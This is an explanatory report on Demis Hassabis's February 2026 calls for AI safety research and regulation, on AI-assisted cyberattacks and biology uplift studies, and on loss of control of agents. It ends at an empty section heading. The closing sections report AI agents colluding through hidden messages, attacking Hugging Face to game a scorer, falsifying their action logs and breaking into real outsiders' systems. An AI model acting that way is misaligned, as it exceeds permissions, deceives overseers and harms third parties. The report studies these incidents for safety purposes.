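# Demis Hassabis's call for urgent AI safety research and "smart regulation" at the February 2026 Delhi summit

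## What Hassabis said in Delhi

Sir Demis Hassabis told the BBC in February 2026 that research into the threats of artificial intelligence (AI) "needs to be done urgently" and that the industry wanted "smart regulation" of "the real risks". He was in New Delhi for the AI Impact Summit, an international meeting. Hassabis is a British AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. At the time of the summit he was chief executive of Google DeepMind, the division of Google that builds its main AI models. He also gave a keynote speech, a Bloomberg Television interview and several shorter talks that week, and some later reports mix wording from different appearances.

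### Hassabis and Google DeepMind

As a teenager, Hassabis worked on simulation games such as Theme Park at the British studio Bullfrog, where he decided at about 16 to make AI his career. He told this story on 17 February 2026 at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bangalore, in a conversation transcribed in IISc's *Fireside Chat*. He said he later studied neuroscience partly because the human brain is the only known proof that a general intelligence is possible. DeepMind joined Google in 2014. In an older interview on the site techyes, Hassabis said it did so because the founders could see that they would need far more computing power, and Google had the most. DeepMind's best-known scientific result is AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the Nobel Prize for that work.

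By 2026 Google DeepMind both did research and supplied products. Hassabis told the Bangalore audience that roughly half his team worked on immediate priorities and half on research that might produce results in 18 months, two years or more. The division's main product is Gemini, a family of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). DeepMind also releases Gemma, a family of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

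Hassabis spoke in Delhi as chief executive of Google DeepMind, with operational responsibility for the laboratory. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that he gave up the post on 5 August 2026. According to messages to staff from Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He also continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery business. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the division's chief technology officer, took charge of Gemini's development as senior vice-president. He reports to Pichai and does not have the title of chief executive. Since August, Hassabis has advised the people with operational responsibility for the laboratory. Reports from autumn 2026, such as the Irish Times' October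 article *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026), therefore call him chair.

### The AI Impact Summit

India hosted the summit at the Bharat Mandapam convention centre from 16 to 20 February 2026. The exhibition stayed open for an extra day, which is probably why some reports say the event ended on the 21st. Representatives of more than 100 countries attended, including more than 20 heads of state or government, according to the Indian prime minister's own account, *Shaping a Human-Centric Future for AI* (Modi, 2026).

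The Delhi summit was the fourth in a series. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, South Korea the second in Seoul in May 2024, and France the third in Paris in February 2025. Switzerland is due to host the next in Geneva in 2027. The name changed from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. India organised its programme around "People, Planet and Progress" and gave much of the week to investment, skills and practical uses of AI.

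Whether this amounted to leaving safety behind is disputed. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist who co-chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, rejects that account in a podcast by Singh and Ravindran (2026), *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*. The government's list of sessions, in Digital India's *Nationwide Momentum in Chip Design as India Prepares Workforce for AI Age* (2026), gives him some support. It includes a track on international coordination of AI safety, with ministers and safety experts at its closing session. But safety had been the whole subject at Bletchley, and only one of the seven working groups in Delhi was responsible for it. Hassabis's call for urgent research into threats was somewhat at odds with the event's emphasis.

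### The BBC interview

Zoe Kleinman, the BBC's technology editor, interviewed Hassabis at the summit, and the BBC published the result on Friday 20 February. The written report, Kleinman and Wain's *Urgent research needed to tackle AI threats, says Google AI boss*, is short, and much of it is paraphrase. The Ghanaian site MyJoyOnline reprinted it word for word. The table separates direct quotations from the reporters' own words.

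| Subject | Hassabis's quoted words | The reporters' paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Research | "needs to be done urgently" | The subject is more research on the threats of AI |
| Regulation | "smart regulation"; "the real risks" | The industry wants it |
| Protection | "robust guardrails" | They are important against the most serious threats from autonomous systems |
| Main threats | "bad actors" | The other threat is losing control of systems as they become more powerful |
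| Slowing down | "only one player in the ecosystem" | His firm has an important role to play |
| Regulators | "the hard thing" | This refers to keeping up with the pace of AI development |
| China | "slightly"; "only a matter of months" | The US and the West are ahead, but China could catch up |
| His firm's record | "We don't always get things right"; "we get it more correct than most" | He feels a responsibility to balance being "bold and responsible" |
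| The next ten years | "a superpower"; "taste and creativity and judgement" | AI will widen what people can create, and technical education will stay useful |

Reporters quote Hassabis most fully on the least contentious subject, the value of a scientific education, where they give his complete sentences. On research, regulation, guardrails and the two main threats, the first four rows of the table, they quote only fourteen words in all, in five fragments. None of the fragments mentions control. The idea that people might lose control of AI systems appears only in the reporters' paraphrase, so readers can't rely much on the exact words, although nothing suggests that the paraphrase is wrong.

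"The real risks" implies that some of the risks people worry about are less real, or at least less deserving of regulation. The report does not record which risks Hassabis had in mind or what would make regulation "smart". "Guardrails" has a clearer meaning. In AI, the word covers technical and organisational measures meant to prevent, detect or limit harmful behaviour by a system, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests or a rule that a person must approve certain actions.

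Hassabis applied the word "urgently" to research. The phrase "urgent regulation" in the same report comes from a speech at the summit by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The written report contains no direct appeal by Hassabis for international cooperation. Kleinman and Wain attributed the call for more global governance of AI to "many tech leaders and politicians", then reported the US delegation's refusal. Because the attribution comes straight after Hassabis's remarks on regulation, a reader could easily count him among those leaders, but the reporters did not say so.

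### The keynote and the approach of AGI

Hassabis had given his keynote the day before, on 19 February, in a fifteen-minute slot. Its tone was different, and in the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Demis Hassabis* (2026), he never uses the words "risk", "threat" or "regulation". He spoke of approaching the technology with "humility", because nobody yet has all the answers about how it will develop. He proposed using the scientific method to find out what the systems can do, building guardrails and monitoring for them, and working out how to make sure they serve the purposes people want. He also said that society has to be bold in using AI for science and medicine. The call for research in the BBC interview reads like a more urgent version of the same programme.

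In the keynote, Hassabis also gave an estimate that the BBC report lacks, saying that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was on the horizon, "maybe within the next five years". Two days earlier in Bangalore, he had given a demanding definition of AGI as a system that can show all the cognitive capabilities humans have, and said he had kept to this definition for decades. He suggested testing for it by training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it can arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He thought systems that could pass were "still a few years away".

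The Tribune's *"Today's AI cannot make long-term coherent plans," says DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (2026) records three gaps that Hassabis described in the AI systems of February 2026. Developers trained models and then froze them, so the models did not keep learning from experience once they were in use. Models could plan over short periods but could not plan over years as people do. Their abilities were also "jagged": a system that won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad could still fail at elementary mathematics if someone posed the question in an unusual way.

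Hassabis's estimates for the arrival of AGI varied during the week. On 18 February he put it "in the next 5-8 years", according to Lokmat Times' *AI most transformative tech of human history; Summit comes at critical moment* (2026), and a day later he said perhaps within five. He was probably giving a rough estimate both times, not revising his forecast. In his August message to staff he gave no number and wrote that AGI felt "close at hand".

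The most widely repeated line of Hassabis's keynote compared AGI with the Industrial Revolution. He said AGI would have something like ten times the impact at ten times the speed, over a decade rather than a century. At a round table with the prime minister that afternoon, he multiplied the two figures and concluded that this is "kind of 100 times the impact of the industrial revolution", according to Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary* (2026). Ten times the change in a tenth of the time makes the yearly rate of change 100 times as high, but the total impact is still ten times as large. Hassabis offered the figure as one way to "quantify" the large change he expects. It cannot be checked as a prediction because he did not say whether he was measuring output, income or something broader.

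The speed matters for safety. If a century of adjustment has to fit into ten years, legislators and safety researchers have far less time to learn from mistakes than people had with factories and railways.

### The Bloomberg interview and the appeal for cooperation

Hassabis explained his two categories of risk more fully in a Bloomberg Television interview that was in the news by 19 February. Deccan Chronicle's *Google DeepMind CEO Warns of AI Risks, Calls for Global Cooperation* carries Bloomberg's text. The first category is bad actors who use beneficial technologies for harm. The second is technical risk from increasingly autonomous systems. As systems become more independent, he said, they will be "more useful, more agent-like", and they will also have more potential for "doing things that maybe we didn't intend when we designed them".

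"Agent-like" refers to AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. An agent might book a trip or find and fix a bug in a program, where an ordinary chatbot would only give advice. Hassabis attributes both the usefulness and the danger of agents to their autonomy, which makes it hard to remove the danger and keep the usefulness. His wording to Bloomberg is also milder than the BBC's paraphrase, because operators may still be able to stop a system that does something its designers did not intend, whereas losing control means they cannot reliably do so.

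Hassabis also called for international cooperation in this interview. He doubted that existing institutions were strong enough for what was coming, and he pointed out that a digital technology crosses borders. "There has to be some element of international cooperation," he said, "or maybe at least minimum standards" for how countries and companies deploy it. In his keynote that week, he called international summits "critical" for encouraging dialogue and cooperation. At a research symposium on 18 February, he said that international dialogue and cooperation were "essential" if the world was to share the benefits of AI and manage its dangers, as DQIndia's *India to champion edge AI solutions with real-world impact* (2026) reported. None of these accounts quotes him using the phrase "global governance", which the US delegation rejected, and "minimum standards" could mean a good deal less.

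He had been making this argument for years. In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, he told the Guardian that the world should take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis* quotes his suggestion to start with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, and build from there. By the Paris summit he sounded less hopeful. He told Axios (2025) that rules for AI work only if most nations agree to them, and that agreement was getting harder. His request in Delhi for "at least" minimum standards seems more modest than his 2023 proposal, but one television answer is weak evidence that he had lowered his aims.

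### Rewordings in later reports

Some accounts of the week attribute words to Hassabis that he did not use, most often "strong safeguards". The BBC had quoted him as saying "robust guardrails". The Turkish agency Anadolu rewrote the BBC report and paraphrased this as "strong safeguards", without quotation marks. Its Malaysian partner, Bernama, distributed that version on 22 February as *Google's AI boss calls for more research on threats posed by AI* (2026). The paraphrase is fair, but anyone who puts it in quotation marks is quoting the agency rather than Hassabis.

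The same text, as printed in Malay Mail's *Google's AI boss calls for urgent research into threats* (2026), also changes the meaning slightly where it reports Hassabis acknowledging that regulators "are struggling" to match the speed of AI. In the BBC's version, he said that keeping up was "the hard thing" for them, which describes the difficulty of the job without judging how well they are doing it.

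Other outlets mixed up remarks he made on different occasions. TelecomLive's *From India AI Summit stage, Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis cautions everyone* places his warning about two risks on the summit stage, but its quotation comes from the Bloomberg interview, and the keynote transcript mentions neither risk. Mugglehead, a business news site, combined "smart regulation" from the BBC interview with the minimum standards from the Bloomberg interview, as if he had made a single statement. Both outlets also wrote of bad actors "weaponising" AI. Bloomberg's paraphrase was that they might repurpose beneficial technologies in harmful ways, which covers fraud as well as weapons.

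Hassabis's forecast of AGI also became more certain in the retelling. In the summary above its transcript of the keynote, Digital Watch wrote that he warned AGI is "likely" within five years, but in the transcript he says "maybe".

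## Misuse of AI by "bad actors"

Hassabis's phrase "bad actors" refers to misuse, which is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. Examples include a fraudster who has a model write convincing emails and a spy who sends an AI agent into a ministry's network. Because the intention has to come from a person, misuse does not include the 2026 break-ins by AI agents that nobody had told to attack.

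### Uplift

Criminals and spies operated long before AI, so an attacker's use of a model is weak evidence that AI made the attack more harmful. Researchers therefore try to measure uplift, the extra harm an attacker can do with AI compared with other available tools, such as search engines, textbooks and ordinary hacking software. If a model only repeats what a search engine would have found just as quickly, the uplift is close to zero, even if the answer looks alarming.

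AI can make each attack more likely to succeed or let an attacker make more attacks. Suppose a criminal group without AI attempts 100 break-ins a month and 2% succeed. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Invented case | Attempts a month | Success rate | Successful break-ins | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 2% | 2 | none |
| Better attacks | 100 | 6% | 6 | 4 |
| More attacks | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 18 |
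| More but cruder attacks | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 8 |

With the cruder attacks, each attempt is half as likely to succeed as it was without AI, yet the group breaks into five times as many networks. Anyone who judged the AI by the quality of a single attack would miss this increase. The uplift also depends on what the group could have done without AI. If free scanning software without AI would have let it make 800 attempts with the same 2% success rate, it would have had 16 successes anyway, and the uplift from "more attacks" would fall from 18 to 4.

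The number of attempts matters a great deal in cybercrime, because each attempt takes few resources and attackers lose little when one fails. Very few people attempt a biological attack, but a single success could be catastrophic, so the chance that any one attempt works matters much more there.

### The argument and its premises

The case for treating misuse as a serious and growing threat rests on three premises:

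- The abilities that make AI useful also make it harmful.
- Attackers gain from those abilities before defenders have adapted.
- Nobody can fully restrict access to them.

The overlap between useful and harmful abilities is well established in software, where finding a flaw is the first step both to fixing it and to exploiting it. Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* reports that, according to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, frontier models help both defenders and attackers find weaknesses faster and on a larger scale. ARTEX, the attack tool that officials discussed most in autumn 2026, began as an open-source program for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with permission to find its holes. Attackers were abusing it within weeks of its release in July, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are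 Hitting Governments* (2026). Some requests, however, have few legitimate uses, and a developer can train a model to refuse those without making it much less useful.

It is less certain whether attackers will gain first. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, thinks AI will probably help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. His colleague Ollie Whitehouse told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of software updates as AI uncovers old flaws in quick succession, according to The Record. This favours attackers, who need only one important update that somebody has missed, while defenders have to install them all. The NCSC hopes that defensive AI agents will eventually find weaknesses and contain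 breaches at machine speed, but Futurescot describes this as a vision for the future.

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said on 3 November that AI was also helping defenders find and fix flaws faster than ever. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The attackers' advantage therefore seems real but temporary, and how long it lasts depends largely on how quickly organisations install the fixes.

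The premise about access is easy to accept, since no restriction on software is likely to be complete. How much a partial restriction achieves is less clear, and depends on whether people use a model through its developer or download it.

### Cyberattacks in autumn 2026

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November 2026, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, with organisations in several sectors reporting incidents. The attackers used what the agency calls agentic offensive frameworks, software that lets AI agents carry out the steps of an intrusion. The most prominent was ARTEX, which was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October.

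According to Martin, the NCSC found that these frameworks work faster than human attackers, search more exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run. It also said that they exploit no new weaknesses and give a typical attacker no new capability, yet it credited them with "an uplift in capability". The last two statements are compatible if the uplift comes mostly from speed and volume, as in the hypothetical case of more attacks at the same success rate. Similarly, the agency's annual review, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), predicts that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attackers' work but leave their goals much the same.

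A week later, on 1 December, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking range, or practice network, built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the testers had not planted a flaw in the network for the models to find. The result is evidence of what models can do, though criminals may not have access to these two. It suggests that AI-assisted attacks could improve in quality as well as grow in number.

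The FBI issued its own warning on 5 December. According to the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement. The bureau described a broader shift towards "largely automated" attacks. As Skinner (2026) explained in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, US agencies now use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because of an executive order, so the term does not mean that the attackers have superhuman systems.

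ThreatRoundup noted that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, so these campaigns count as misuse even where agents do most of the work. The FBI did not name any victims or culprits or say how many incidents there were. The US cybersecurity agency CISA said that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. This statement and the British assessment are good evidence that AI-assisted attacks are widespread, but they aren't enough to calculate how much damage AI has added.

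Companies in Japan must report a breach of personal information to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering it. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the commission received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June 2026, and then 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) puts the September figure at 303. The daily average therefore rose about fivefold, from about 10 in September to 52 in early October. The total since April had reached 2,094, compared with 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year. The true total may be higher, because the figures exclude financial and telecommunications firms.

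The count is less useful for measuring AI's part in the rise, because the commission's figures do not separate breaches involving AI tools from the rest. Nippon.com wrote only that many "are thought to be" the work of attackers using such tools. The number of reports can also grow faster than the number of attacks, because a single breach at a cloud provider can oblige many of its customers to report. Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reports that an attack on one Japanese information service on 13 November led to breaches at about 2,200 companies. A private survey cited in the same article found that breaches at providers of business cloud services had risen from fewer than 10 a month until the summer to 52 in November. Some of October's rise may therefore reflect a change in targets. But reporting alone is unlikely to explain the increase, which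 came during the period when the NCSC saw its "marked rise" and the FBI recorded AI-enabled campaigns.

### The Binance theft

The largest theft of the autumn is a weaker example of AI misuse than headlines suggested. On 29 October 2026, North Korean hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Other companies froze around $2.5 billion of it, leaving Binance with a net loss of roughly $3.8 billion, according to *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (Roberts, 2026).

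The Binance hack began in June, and the company published its first account of it on 3 November. The hackers got into two engineers' computers through a fake job interview and malicious software hidden in an advert, then drained the money through a third engineer's machine. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that on 20 October the hackers also used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help reach two more engineers' machines.

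Segal argues that only the victim's AI was new. The other steps included a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad employee permission, and "none of it required a model". Roberts agrees that there is no evidence that AI agents carried out the attack. But he infers that the thieves were at least using AI to improve their methods, based on the attack's speed and the way they spread the money over thousands of wallets. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said afterwards that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now" (24/7 Wall St., *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026).

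Segal says the hackers could have done most of it without AI, and Roberts says AI probably made them faster. Both could be true. Roberts's inference is fairly weak, since ordinary scripts can also move money quickly and he was writing the day before Binance published its account. Zhao was speaking about hacking in general and did not identify a step in this theft that depended on AI. He also had some reason to prefer an explanation that made the theft look hard to prevent. Segal has an interest too, because his company sells a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, but his list of steps fits Binance's account. Judging by the public evidence, the hackers seem to have gained little from their own use of AI.

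The hijacked tool still fits the definition of misuse, because people used an AI system to cause harm they intended, even though the system belonged to the victim. The FBI's December warning describes a related weakness in which attackers hide instructions in emails, invoices or customer requests that a company's AI tool will read. The bureau recommends requiring a person's approval before such a tool can make payments or change records. Adopting AI can therefore make a company easier to attack, whatever tools the attackers have.

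### Whether ordinary security is enough

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that AI misuse deserves special concern. The NCSC says that the attacks exploit familiar weaknesses and that established good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. The frameworks are also noisy and, for now, easy to detect. On this view, the problem is poor security, which is decades old, and the answer is to install updates, remove unused accounts and limit what each employee can access.

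The reply is that agents make attacks faster and cheaper. An agent can now take minutes to find a forgotten password or an unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years. In the invented example, 2% of attempts succeed, so a group that goes from 100 to 1,000 attempts a month has 20 successes instead of 2. Its potential victims would have to cut the success rate to 0.2% to return to the old number of break-ins. Many organisations were not following good practice even before the attacks sped up.

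Some good security practice also has to change. The FBI warns that attackers using AI quickly combine several minor configuration errors to gain control of a system. It therefore advises organisations to automate their first responses, such as cancelling stolen credentials and isolating affected machines, and to have staff review them afterwards. It also recommends automated network testing, because the usual occasional tests measure resistance to attackers working at human speed.

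The sceptic is right about the type of attack and mostly right about the remedy, but that doesn't mean the harm is small. The sceptic's point narrows Hassabis's call for research, because much of the protection against AI-assisted hacking in 2026 consists of measures that engineers already understand but organisations have not carried out.

### Biological uplift

People who worry about catastrophic misuse often worry most about biology, where a model might help an untrained person produce a dangerous pathogen. Researchers cannot measure this risk by waiting for incidents, so they run controlled studies with harmless tasks or tests of knowledge.

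*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised controlled trial in which novices attempted complex biological tasks in a physical laboratory, with or without help from large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. It was the largest and longest trial of its kind when it appeared in February. The models did not raise the share of people who finished the work in the time allowed, but they made it easier to start a task, and the novices who used them got further through the procedures. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The researchers suggest that people learn some laboratory skills, such as keeping samples free of contamination or judging by eye whether cells are healthy, better by watching than by reading.

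The result counts against the idea that a mid-2025 chatbot could turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker. It is less reassuring about later systems, because the models tested are more than a year old and AI has improved greatly since. The finding about partial progress also suggests that the models helped somewhat, though it comes from exploratory analyses, which are weaker evidence than a trial's main test. With more time, participants might have turned some of that progress into finished work. The trial tested novices, so it doesn't show how much a model would help a trained biologist, who already has the practical skills and may lack only specific knowledge.

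Another study from the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), used only computer-based tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked through written and multiple-choice problems over two months. Another 47 people, with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience, did longer coding and agent-based tasks, usually one each. A study like this can cover many more topics than a laboratory trial, and its eight problem sets ranged from virology to general molecular biology. But it measures knowledge and problem-solving, and the laboratory trial suggests that strong results on such tests overstate how much a model helps with laboratory work.

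AI's help to people trying to make biological weapons is therefore much less well documented than its help to hackers. The case for urgency rests more on how bad one successful attack would be, and on the fact that people exposed to a new disease can't be protected as quickly as software can be updated.

### Restricting access and open-weight models

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can limit misuse by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, watching for suspicious use, closing accounts and, if necessary, withdrawing the model. The developer loses most of these options with an open-weight model. Anyone who downloads one can run it privately, where the developer can't see the requests or the answers, and can train it further until it stops refusing. If the developer later discovers a danger, it can't recall the copies.

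The NCSC attributed the low cost of the autumn attacks largely to the spread of attack frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets other software use a model that runs on its developer's computers, and the resellers sell this access illegally. Attackers can therefore use closed models too, but the developer of a closed model can still find the account and shut it.

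The history of ARTEX suggests that withdrawing software achieves little once copies are in circulation. ARTEX is a program that directs AI models, not a model itself, but it is just as easy to copy. The code-sharing site GitHub stopped hosting it on 8 October. A count found 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November, of which 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the removal, according to ThreatRoundup, which took the figures from The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). The removal did not stop the tool from spreading, although some of the panels belonged to researchers and security testers, and nobody knows how many there would have been without it.

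Hassabis made open models central to his warning in July. He called today's AI-driven cyber risks "warning shots" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. He said that within 18 months, or by around the start of 2028, those capabilities and far graver biological and nuclear threats could exist in open-source models beyond any government's control. The published laboratory evidence on biology does not yet support or rule out this forecast. He also said that the major laboratories' more powerful closed models would pose risks. His own interests are mixed, since Google DeepMind gives away the weights of Gemma but sells access to its main product, Gemini, which is closed, so stricter rules on open models could help the company.

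Open weights have benefits that a ban would remove. A hospital or a small security firm can use an open model to check its own systems without sending private data to another company, and researchers can study how the model works. The danger depends on what the model can do, so a weak open model may add nothing to what an attacker already has. Once the weights of a highly capable model are released, neither the developer nor a regulator can control access to it, so testing has to identify the danger before release.

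## Losing control of autonomous systems

Hassabis told Bloomberg in Delhi that as AI systems become more independent, they become more useful but also more likely to do things their designers did not intend. Both effects come from the permissions people give the systems. An agent that can edit files, run programs and download missing parts can finish a job alone, but it may break something or access something its user never thought to forbid. Nobody intends this kind of harm, which distinguishes it from misuse.

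### Four kinds of failure

People use "losing control" to describe failures that vary widely in seriousness. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to cut its file storage costs. The table shows four ways this could go wrong.

| Failure | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | The system tries to follow its instructions and makes a mistake | It misreads the dates on some files and deletes current ones |
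| Unsanctioned action | The system does something its operators did not permit | It uses a manager's password to delete another department's files |
| Misaligned aim | The system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended | It tries to lower the figure in the cost report, so it moves charges to an account that the report leaves out |
| Irreversible loss of control | The system acts against its operators' intentions and they can never regain the ability to stop or correct it | It runs copies of itself on outside computers that the company cannot find or shut down |

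Operators lose control of an autonomous system when it acts against their intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Loss of control therefore depends on the operators as well as the system. A system with a misaligned aim may still be easy to switch off, and an unsanctioned action does not prove that a system has such an aim, since vague instructions can also lead to one. Loss of control can be temporary, for example if staff need three days to shut an agent out of their network, but the damage may last longer because nobody can take back stolen data.

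### From autonomy to loss of control

In that sentence, Hassabis explains why agents might misbehave, but not why people might lose control of them. AI safety researchers commonly add three claims to the observation that autonomy is growing. First, training does not give developers full control over a system's goals. They reward a model for behaviour that scores well, so it may learn to seek a high score instead of what they wanted the score to measure. Second, oversight weakens as systems become more capable, because they do more work than people can review and may find ways around the checks. Third, agents can do more harm as organisations connect them to more important systems. If all of this is true, an agent will sooner or later do something serious that its operators notice too late or can't undo.

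The argument depends on every step, because reliable aims would make autonomy fairly safe, and good oversight would catch bad aims before they did much harm. It does not require a system to be conscious or to want power.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when hundreds of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

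The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. This is impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the programs. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone. About 95% of those that later joined the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its usual cyber safeguards switched off.

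Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some found they could leave messages for one another in an internal library of software packages, and between 8 and 13 July about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could have got full marks without the attack by submitting the flags they already had.

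About 700 agents took part. Wijk and colleagues found that many had recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few showed some restraint. One refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it would have meant manipulating a real person. No agent alerted a human, and the investigators found only three to six cases in which one considered doing so.

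Some agents also learned to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, although all those the investigators found were small, obvious tests. When agents gave a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer. They also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but rarely about hiding from people.

The attack weakened greatly early on 12 July, when many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended the agents' runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

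These actions were clearly unsanctioned, and the agents' aim was misaligned, since they pursued a passing score by means that the instructions had ruled out. The episode also seems to meet the definition of a temporary loss of control, though less clearly, because OpenAI tried to correct the fault and failed. In late June, agents had already gained administrator access to the same software library and used it to exchange messages. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI investigated, paused some tests and replaced the library with a fresh copy. It restarted the experiments on 7 July, and within about a day agents were communicating again. Any loss of control was reversible, because people could still end the agents' runs and cancel their access.

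The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the account of motives. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse them. The investigators were slow to catch errors these agents made, and they could not rule out that the model had misled them. OpenAI did not pay for the work, but it chose the dates they studied and could remove non-public information. The inquiry also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the attacking agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

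### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, searched about 141,000 of its own test runs for similar cases. It reported three on 30 July. It announced a fourth in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), after widening the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and finding nothing else as serious.

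In all four incidents, a Claude model looking for a flag in a simulated network broke into real systems belonging to outsiders. The model had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error in the test environment had left the connection open. The models worked for 10 to 34 hours in each run.

The case that worries Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

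Anthropic tested that explanation by restarting the model from points in the middle of the transcript and changing the evidence it saw. With clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. It therefore seems that the model could read the evidence correctly but interpreted it in whatever way let it continue the task.

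Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise because its name resembled the fictional target's. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model checked whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and stopped once it found its mistake. In most reruns it carried on, so its stopping the first time may have been luck. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has studied this case less closely than the others.

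In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to think that their targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have relied on the models' statements about their beliefs. It now attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment it calls biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between agents and no attempt to conceal evidence. The harsher assessment is fairly credible because a company has reasons to play down its products' faults. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently.

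### Tests in weakened sandboxes

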